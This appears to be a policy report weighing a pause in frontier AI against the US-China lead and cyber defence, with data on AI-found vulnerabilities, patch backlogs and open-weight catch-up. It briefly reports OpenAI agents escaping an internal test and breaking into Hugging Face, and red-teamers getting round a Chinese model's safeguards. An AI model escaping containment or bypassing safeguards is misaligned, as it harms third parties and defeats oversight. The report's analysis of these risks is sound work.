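People in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that tighter controls on China would make them more comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how far ahead the United States would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from their policies that the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. She thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical, and that unless Americans face their anxiety about China, "get ahead first" will always be an argument against slowing down.

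American policy on chips changed in a similar way. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but now aimed for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Amodei used much the same language in September 2026, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

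Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months is more specific, but it is a target for 2028, and the paper doesn't say that the United States could slow down once it reached that lead. In the favourable scenario, the lead is still growing. Amodei has since distinguished slowing from stopping. In November 2026 he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he proposed speed limits on self-improvement in the same essay (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic has also accepted some short delays with today's lead, so Qian's description doesn't fit everyone who worries about China.

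The best reply to Qian is that published tests can't reveal everything China has. Anthropic says Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones to themselves, which would make release dates a poorer guide to their progress. Sarah Kreps, in the collection that bears her name, argues that uncertainty about rivals' abilities causes more instability than the abilities themselves. She takes this as a reason for faster and more open development, but it also supports keeping a reserve in case China is closer than it looks.

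The size of such a reserve can be calculated. Suppose China needs nine months to catch up, and the United States needs three months for its next training run after the pause. In Gan's near-worst case, where China concentrates as much compute as the leader has, it catches up in about four and a half months. Reserving four and a half months to cover that possibility would leave room for a pause of only six weeks. A one-year pause would need a much larger lead. Including the three-month training run, China's catch-up time would have to be at least 15 months even in the near-worst case, and so about 30 months normally if that case again halved it. Today, a catch-up time of nine months corresponds to a lead of about six months. At the same ratio, 30 months would require a lead of about 20 months, towards the top of the range Anthropic wants.

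Policymakers could dispute each of these numbers, but with a stated reserve they would at least know when a slowdown became acceptable. If they left their fear of secret progress unspecified, no measured lead would ever be large enough to remove it.

### Evidence that would favour either case

The case for a decisive advantage would be stronger if frontier AI kept making equal gains in less time, without compute growing correspondingly faster, and if China's lag grew at the same time. It would be weaker if progress levelled off once AI was doing most of the research, or if Chinese laboratories began to accelerate in the same way a few months later.

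Mythos is a test of the value of having a model early. By scaling01's trend lines, China will match it about 11 months after Anthropic announced it. A lead of that length has lasting value if American agencies use it to gain access or intelligence that China can't undo even with an equal model, but much less if China soon makes up the difference. Outsiders may never learn which happened, since governments keep such operations secret.

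Armed forces could test this by repeating the same exercise with models released six months apart. A large improvement with the newer model would support the view that each month of lead matters. If the results depended mainly on data quality and staff training, adoption would matter more than the lead.

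## Does AI now favour cyber attackers or defenders?

At the end of 2026, AI probably favours attackers against organisations that install updates slowly or depend on equipment that nobody repairs any more. Software makers that can search their own code and fix it quickly have probably gained from AI. Finding and exploiting flaws now takes much less work, but people still have to approve each repair and install it on every affected machine.

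### From flaw to patch

The contest between attackers and defenders begins when someone finds a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Finding one used to require scarce experts. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) reports that in June the start-up depthfirst ran an AI agent over FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and found 21 unknown flaws for about $1,000, some of them dating from 2003.

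A defender who finds a flaw reports it to the software's maintainers, who check that it is real, write a patch and make sure the patch doesn't break anything else. An attacker keeps the flaw secret and builds an exploit, a working method of using it. An attack that comes before the maintainers know about the flaw is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to prepare.

AI can write both exploits and patches. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mentions CodeMender, a Google system that repairs flaws automatically. But maintainers have to be sure a repair is right, while an attacker whose exploit fails can often try again. Many maintainers are also volunteers. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that in January Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for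 reported flaws because AI-written reports were swamping his team.

Once the maintainers publish a patch, attackers can use it to locate the flaw, and AI can turn that knowledge into an exploit within hours. Attackers then try to strike before users install the patch. Users often need longer than a few hours, because an update can break a working system and careful organisations test it first. After a series of outages at large companies this autumn, Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks partly blamed "unintended consequences of patching and configuration changes", according to International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, which leaves little time for testing.

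Some devices never get a patch. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, published 14 flaws in a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration. It saw the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the American national vulnerability database. The manufacturer stopped issuing patches for the controller in March, so a shop can only disconnect it from the internet or replace it. According to Clubic, French investigators found that hackers who sabotaged the fridges of about 700 supermarkets had broken into controllers of this make, among other equipment. France blames the sabotage on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

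### How fast hacking ability is growing

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a fixed set, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is almost a threefold increase each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

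The trend before Mythos is fairly solid, since leaving out any one model only moves the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5 months. The newest results are harder to interpret because only six tasks in the test would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can't measure how much longer a task the model could complete.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separated two skills that Anthropic had announced together. It measured one of them, exploiting flaws, by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

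It was unclear how much Mythos helped in practice with finding flaws. In May, soon after some of them got access to Mythos, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at a level 262% above that of 2025. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, so people were searching much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already checked.

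Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw, but attackers then have to exploit it and defenders have to repair it. If AI gets much better only at exploiting flaws, attackers therefore benefit more. Defenders still benefit somewhat, because a model can prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it. Epoch AI thinks Mythos helps defenders mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

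AISI's latest measurement, from 1 December, used its Zero Energy test, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target part of the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI spent five months building the test, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that a model solved it "the first time we used it".

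A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, an attacker could afford to try hundreds of targets.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no people or AI systems were responding to the intrusion, and that one important Windows protection was off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without a password. But the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, considers it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest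 models could break into some British company networks by themselves, but he warns that the test doesn't show that AI could get past a capable security team.

Safeguards on the leading American models will protect defenders only until models without such safeguards catch up. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027.

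### Recorded flaws and known exploitation

Software makers and researchers register flaws under a shared numbering system called CVE. On 13 November VulnCheck's count for 2026 passed 100,000. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a separate count of 97,664 by the following morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic's programme for Mythos accounts for only about 0.5% of the year's flaws, so many other people must be using AI to search.

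Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, which is the number of flaws added to its list of exploited ones divided by the number published in the same period. Many of the exploited flaws are older, so this isn't the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw. Google's threat researchers looked only at flaws published in 2026 and found that attackers had used 0.23% of them by August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

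| Measure | Counted by | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws a month | Google | 10.5 in 2025 | 18 in January–August 2026 |
| Zero-days exploited a month | Google | 8 in 2025 | 11 in January–August 2026 |
| Flaws added to the exploited list each month | VulnCheck | 83 in January–June 2026 | About 195 from July to mid-November 2026 |
| Median days from publication to known exploitation | VulnCheck | 120 in 2025 | 80 in January–June 2026 |

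The share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady while the total number of flaws has grown fast, so attackers are exploiting many more of them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 additions to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. By mid-November the year's total was 1,363, so the monthly rate had more than doubled since June. Some of that increase may come from better reporting, but Google's separate figures also rose.

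The fall from 120 to 80 days is weaker evidence that attackers are getting faster, because when far more flaws are new, the flaws that attackers use will tend to be newer too, even if attackers work no faster. The number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200 in the first half of the year. Clubic reports that the median has fallen further since the summer.

Google's researchers attribute most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that already had patches. They think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, which would fit the modest rise in zero-days. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) notes that zero-days jumped to 22 in August. One month doesn't establish a trend, but a continued rise would mean attackers were also finding more flaws before defenders did.

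Defenders can help attackers by finding and publishing flaws that attackers then exploit. An AI agent built by the security company Hacktron found a serious flaw in software that companies use for remote support. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups joined within a week. Such exploitation seems to be unusual. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, about the same share as for all flaws.

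The total number of recorded flaws is a poor measure of whether software is becoming safer. It rises when people search harder, even if the software has no more flaws than before, and each flaw that maintainers find and fix makes the software safer. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) dates flaws by when they were published, which can be long after they were discovered. Cloud companies often repair their own services without registering the flaw. Counts of exploited flaws include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so they would omit a zero-day that a spy agency used carefully.

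Published exploits are an even poorer guide. Hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online after two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites, were patched on 21 October. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's reviewers most often rejected such material because it contained no exploit code.

### State-linked hackers and criminals

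In February, Google described hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the four states that American officials worry about most, using AI for research, programming and finding targets. It had not yet seen any of them gain a breakthrough ability, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*.

By May the documented uses were more advanced. A North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive requests to an AI model to analyse known flaws and check exploits. A suspected Chinese group had used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Russian-linked hackers were attacking Ukrainian organisations with malware padded with AI-written code to disguise its purpose. Iran's documented use was more basic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious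 Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026) describes one Iranian group using AI to look up official email addresses.

Criminals reached two milestones before any state was known to have done so. In May Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A criminal group had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by finding the exploit first. In November Google reported a system that studied new patches, wrote exploits and launched them with no human involved. The operator seemed interested in French media and education websites. The system's files contained notes in Russian, but this doesn't show that the Russian state was involved.

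The November report also found that AI attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and are still fairly easy to detect, though Google expects them to become stealthier (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). The tools also let more people launch attacks. The FBI warned that month that one freely available tool let people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against many targets at once (ETV Bharat, *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks*, 2026).

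Google sells security products and promoted a new AI defence service alongside the November report. Its evidence comes largely from misuse of its own Gemini models, break-ins that its investigators handle, and servers that attackers leave exposed. An intelligence agency that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could go entirely unnoticed, so the reports probably understate how much states use AI. They also can't show how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI.

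### Who gains as AI improves?

In theory, defenders have one large advantage because they can test their own code before releasing it and permanently remove flaws. But attackers need only one remaining flaw.

A simple model combines these two points. Suppose a program has N flaws, and attackers and defenders use the same AI, which gives each side a chance q of finding any particular flaw. Of the flaws that defenders find, a share f is repaired on users' machines before an attack. If the two sides search independently, the number of flaws that attackers can use is:

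usable flaws = N × q × (1 − f × q)

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives the following results.

| Chance of finding a given flaw | All repairs arrive in time | 80% arrive in time | 50% arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 50 |

If every repair arrives in time, better AI helps attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders can find nearly every flaw. If only half the repairs arrive in time, attackers keep gaining. A browser that updates itself within days is close to the first case, while the supermarket controller is worse than the second. The same improvement in AI can therefore help one organisation and harm another.

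The model is too pessimistic if both sides tend to find the same flaws, because defenders would then repair flaws that attackers were about to use. There is some evidence of this overlap. AI Central reports that the security firm Calif found a pair of severe PHP flaws in August with an OpenAI model, and that Wiz researchers independently found the same pair days later with a Google model. An attacker could have found them that week too, so the overlap helps only defenders who repair quickly.

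If a large organisation has 200 machines on the internet and each has a 1% chance of an unrepaired flaw, the chance that at least one is open to attack is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. But an attacker who gets in must then avoid detection at every later step. One of AISI's earlier simulated attacks has 32 steps. If monitoring had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step, the intruder would complete all 32 unnoticed only 19% of the time. This is why the NCSC recommends continuous monitoring as well as patching.

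The evidence suggests that, for the next year or so, AI will help attackers against defenders who are slow to patch. Exploitation of flaws that already have patches is rising, models have become much better at writing exploits, and open-weight models reach similar skill a few months later. The evidence does not show that AI can reliably defeat a well-monitored network, because AISI has not published a test of the newest models against one.

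Garrity argues that, for now, giving defenders stronger models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The small rise in zero-days through July fits that view. But his data end in June, and defenders who find a flaw first protect only the users who install the patch.

The argument that AI will favour defenders in the long run assumes that they will eventually run out of flaws to fix. Evidence from curl supports this, since Mythos found almost nothing in code that had already been through years of audits and earlier AI scans. FFmpeg is evidence against it, because a much cheaper search by another company found 21 more flaws after Mythos had found an old one.

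Developers also keep adding flaws. Google counted more than 1,500 new ones in AI-related software alone in the first eight months of 2026, half of them in the tools that companies use to coordinate AI agents. Defenders will gain a lasting advantage only if they remove flaws faster than new code introduces them, and old machines that nobody updates will remain open to attack even then.

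## Would a pause help or harm cyber defence?

A pause of up to about a year would probably help cyber defence a little, as long as defenders kept using existing models and spent the time fixing flaws. AI already finds flaws faster than people can fix them, so a stronger model would mostly add to the backlog. A longer unilateral pause would be riskier, because a rival might eventually have a better hacking model than any defender has.

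A pause would delay the next jump in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because the American companies behind the recent jumps would stop working on another. It would also deny defenders the next generation of tools. But it would do little to stop Chinese and open-weight developers from reaching the level of today's best American models, because they could keep learning from those models.

A pause would give defenders more time but delay their access to better tools. Whether they would benefit overall depends on whether they struggle more to find flaws or to fix them. If they can't find flaws fast enough, each stronger model leads to more repairs, and a pause would leave software less safe than it could be. A pause would do them little harm if they can't fix flaws fast enough, because a stronger model would give them more reports than they can handle.

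### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that less careful developers might soon have similar models. Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first, so it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

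The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 that they considered serious, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. One flaw, in an encryption library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

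Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers by then, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic concluded that software security was now limited by how fast people could check, report and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them.

Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Eighteen days before that release, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly.

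The June release withheld Mythos's hacking skills from the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the released model, Fable 5, passes questions about hacking to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic continued to restrict access to Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. In October it set up three levels of access for qualified security professionals. The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, but defenders still have privileged access to its hacking ability.

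Glasswing combined a release delay with early access for defenders. It was not a pause, because Anthropic went on developing stronger models throughout.

### The repair backlog

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026), a mailing list for security specialists, preserves the May totals for comparison.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
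|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch tripled. Maintainers released about 100 patches a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

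VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck piece, calls the result a staggering failure.

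KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the two counts. The 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have released a patch for, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic waits some weeks after a patch before publishing a flaw's details, which probably explains part of the difference. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs, but even by that count, seven out of eight reported flaws remain unpatched.

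Garrity also notes that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry for a flaw that the company's own models had already found, so the rise reflects a clean-up of the company's records. The rise therefore doesn't support Garrity's inference that other people are finding the flaws first.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches in May. Maintainers were overloaded, some fixed flaws without announcing it, and most of the flaws were still within the 90 days that researchers usually allow before publishing a flaw. The 90-day explanation is weaker now, because that period ended in August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if every patch up to November had fixed a flaw from that group, maintainers would have fixed only about 40% of the group.

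Anthropic says its own bottleneck is human review. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and judged 94% of the ones they checked to be real flaws. To move faster, Anthropic sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them, which shifted the checking to people who were already short of time. By early November, the maintainers of curl had published 34 of Anthropic's reports, of which they had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine.

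Many reports in the backlog are therefore false alarms or describe minor flaws. KIberblick cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity could credit 442 registered flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had used two of them.

Better reports seem to help maintainers fix flaws. KIberblick runs a small service that uses AI to search for flaws, and it checks each one and prepares proof before contacting the maintainers. By its own count, it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Much of the delay may therefore come from how companies report flaws, which a pause in model development would not change.

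Companies that own their code can fix it much faster. Microsoft, one of the Glasswing partners, repairs its own products, and its fixes don't appear in Anthropic's ledger. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) shows Microsoft's monthly fixes rising from 163 in April to 621 in July, 972 in September and 1,415 in October. The October batch was larger than Microsoft's total for 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft credits language models for the increase, but it also uses its own search system, which combines several models, so outsiders can't tell how much Mythos contributed.

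For Microsoft, finding more flaws does lead to more fixes, and during a pause it would miss any flaws that only the next model could find. But much of the work then passes to its customers. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) describes the strain this puts on corporate security teams. Attackers were known to be using only one of the October flaws, and only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared on the US government's list of exploited flaws this year. A team that installs the fixes for those flaws first can remove much of the immediate danger.

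A stronger model could also speed up repairs by writing better patches and raising fewer false alarms. This is the best reason to think a pause could do harm even while repair is the bottleneck. But existing models can already do much of this work. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic explains that these customers were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. For open-source software, a pause would probably slow repairs only a little, because the main limit is the people who must check and accept each patch.

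### When do others reach Mythos's level?

Defenders benefit from early access to a model only until attackers have a similar one without safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* calls this interval preparation time, and in July put it at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, of which AISI has fewer.

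The weaker models were also cheap to use. One simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus got further, but an attacker with many possible targets might prefer the cheaper model.

In July, Chinese models were still clearly less capable than Mythos. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so on 20 of the flaws on average.

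Z.ai narrowed the gap a few weeks later with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. It judged the model so good at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them for anyone to download.

Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic also got round GLM-5.3's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. The company has an interest in portraying Chinese open models as dangerous, since it wants tighter controls on chips for China. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, reached a similar view. It put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the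 leading American systems in hacking, or roughly where they were in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Other results are less favourable to GLM-5.3. In a timed test, it completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was below the April level. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different test.

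The best estimate is that an open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability in late August 2026, just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would match Mythos before the end of the year.

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best American ones, they would match today's best between about April and July 2027. A pause would probably delay that somewhat, because followers slow down as they catch up. With or without a pause, attackers will probably have models that can hack as well as today's best within about a year.

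### An illustration with invented numbers

How much preparation time is worth depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose that a new model has found 100 flaws, and that each month defenders fix 10% of those still open. After t months, the number left is:

open flaws = 100 × 0.9^t

That leaves 66 after four months, 48 after seven and 28 after twelve. The real rate varies widely. The totals on Anthropic's dashboard imply that open-source maintainers fix about 3 to 5% of open reports a month, depending on when the reports arrived. The table also includes a slow rate close to theirs and a fast rate of 20%.

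| Share of open flaws fixed each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 85 | 75 | 61 |
| 10% | 66 | 48 | 28 |
| 20% | 41 | 21 | 7 |

A release delay helps only while attackers have no other way to get the same ability. If a delay kept attackers from getting a model like Mythos for seven months instead of four, defenders who fix 10% of their open flaws each month would have 48 of every 100 left instead of 66. But once someone publishes an open-weight model of equal skill, a longer delay adds almost no benefit. By this measure, most of the value of withholding Mythos Preview's hacking skills ended in August.

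Doubling the speed of repair leaves fewer flaws than those three extra months do. If defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, 41 are left after four months. Faster repair also helps whatever rivals do, and it protects against attackers who find the flaws without AI.

A pause would hardly change how long defenders have to repair the first 100 flaws, because developers behind the frontier are already close to the level needed to find them. Its main benefit would be that no American company builds the model that would expose the next 100, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on whether somebody else builds it.

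### If a rival reaches the next level in secret

During a pause, the flaws that a stronger model would have found stay in the software, and defenders don't know where they are. If China kept developing AI and built such a model first, its hackers could find flaws that no defender had the tools to look for. If the developer kept the model secret, defenders would get no warning from public tests.

In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described three scenarios. In one, the Chinese state keeps a powerful Z.ai model for its own use and gives the public a weakened version. The state avoids well-defended American targets and breaks into the systems of smaller countries and European technology companies. The contributors' estimates of how likely this was ranged from 10% to 45%.

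Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3's weights, so defenders everywhere can use the model on their own code, which they could not do with a secret model. But Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai has removed its public list of 2,436 flaws that GLM-5.3 found in 269 open-source projects. The company says it will publish future findings through state databases, which gives the government more control over what outsiders learn.

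To see how much this danger matters in the illustration, suppose that without a pause, a stronger American model finds another 100 flaws in month 6, and attackers match that model in month 12. With a pause, defenders find none of those 100, and a rival may or may not have a model that strong by month 12. The table shows how many flaws attackers could use in month 12 in each case.

| Share of open flaws fixed each month | No pause | Pause, rival falls short | Pause, rival reaches the next level |
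|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 140 | 61 | 161 |
| 10% | 81 | 28 | 128 |
| 20% | 33 | 7 | 107 |

At the 10% repair rate, a pause leaves fewer usable flaws on average if the rival's chance of success is below 53%. That threshold rises to 78% at a 4% rate and falls to 26% at 20%. The case for a pause is stronger when repair is slow, because defenders could do little with a better model's findings.

A rival is unlikely to gain a secret lead during a one-year pause. On the earlier estimates, Chinese laboratories would need about nine months to match today's American models. They would then have nobody to follow and would do research at about a quarter of the American speed, so another six months' worth of American progress would take them about two years. A rival could gain a lead sooner in hacking alone by concentrating on it. If Beijing put most of the country's chips into one project, it might reach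 the next level within the year.

Averages also leave out who knows about the flaws and how they might be used. Without a pause, both sides know about most of the usable flaws, and many attackers may compete to use them. After a pause that lets one state gain a secret lead, that state may know about 100 flaws that nobody else does, and could save them for a war. A government that feared a single devastating attack more than many smaller ones would accept a pause only if the chance of a secret lead was well below 53%.

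Even when defenders don't know about a flaw, they can make break-ins harder by requiring a second proof of identity at login, keeping detailed records of activity and closing off unneeded services. Mythos Preview also helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, and existing models could go on doing such work during a pause. None of this fully replaces finding flaws before attackers do.

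### A full pause or early access for defenders?

Giving chosen defenders early access to new models addresses the fear that a rival is developing AI in secret better than a pause does, because American companies keep building stronger models and those defenders use them first. A company can offer early access without waiting for China or even its own competitors.

Limiting who gets a finished model does less to prevent dangers that arise before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from a test inside the company, so such limits would not have stopped them. A stronger model could also be stolen from a company's data centre, and the thief would gain its hacking ability without the safeguards. A pause avoids both problems for models that don't exist yet.

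Most organisations also don't get early access. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. Everyone else benefits when a member patches widely used software, but only after installing the patch. Hospitals, small companies and poorer countries may not install it before attackers catch up, and they can't use the model to search software they wrote themselves.

If companies release a new generation every few months, each round of early access begins before maintainers have fixed the flaws found in the last one. A company could instead delay the next round until, for example, maintainers had patched most of the serious flaws. Open-weight models would limit how long it could usefully wait.

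During a pause, companies could still give many more defenders access to existing models, and use the chips freed from training to check the tens of thousands of candidate vulnerabilities that no outside firm has reviewed. Engineers could also improve the software that runs around a model, such as programs that sort its reports and test its patches. This would give defenders better tools without a stronger model, though attackers could build similar software around their own models.

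Defenders could benefit from such a pause only if someone paid for software repairs. Anthropic launched Glasswing with up to $100 million in free use of its model, but $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. More money for maintainers would speed up repairs whether or not development paused.

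## What happened when companies and states held back?

No country has yet paused frontier AI development. The nearest evidence comes from companies that halted parts of their own work in 2026 and from two Cold War cases in which states gave up weapons work. The companies stopped for weeks without visibly falling behind, but their halts were too short and partial to show how a national pause would affect the American lead. In both Cold War cases, the Soviet Union secretly prepared or continued weapons work while the United States held back, but it gained no decisive advantage.

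| Case | What stopped | For how long | Outside check | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | None published | Anthropic also paused, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 |
| Anthropic, 2026–27 | Pretraining of the next model, some releases | At least six weeks | None published | Google released four models |
| Cryptography, December 2026 | Possibly some code-breaking research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
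| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | American, British and Soviet tests | 34 months | Distant instruments, no inspectors | France tested, then the Soviet Union resumed |
| Biological weapons, from 1969 | The American offensive programme | Permanently | No inspectors | The Soviet Union expanded its own programme |

### OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company shut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It let each kind of work resume once that work was secure. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, 38 days after it disclosed the breach, according to its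 *Path to Astra* (2026).

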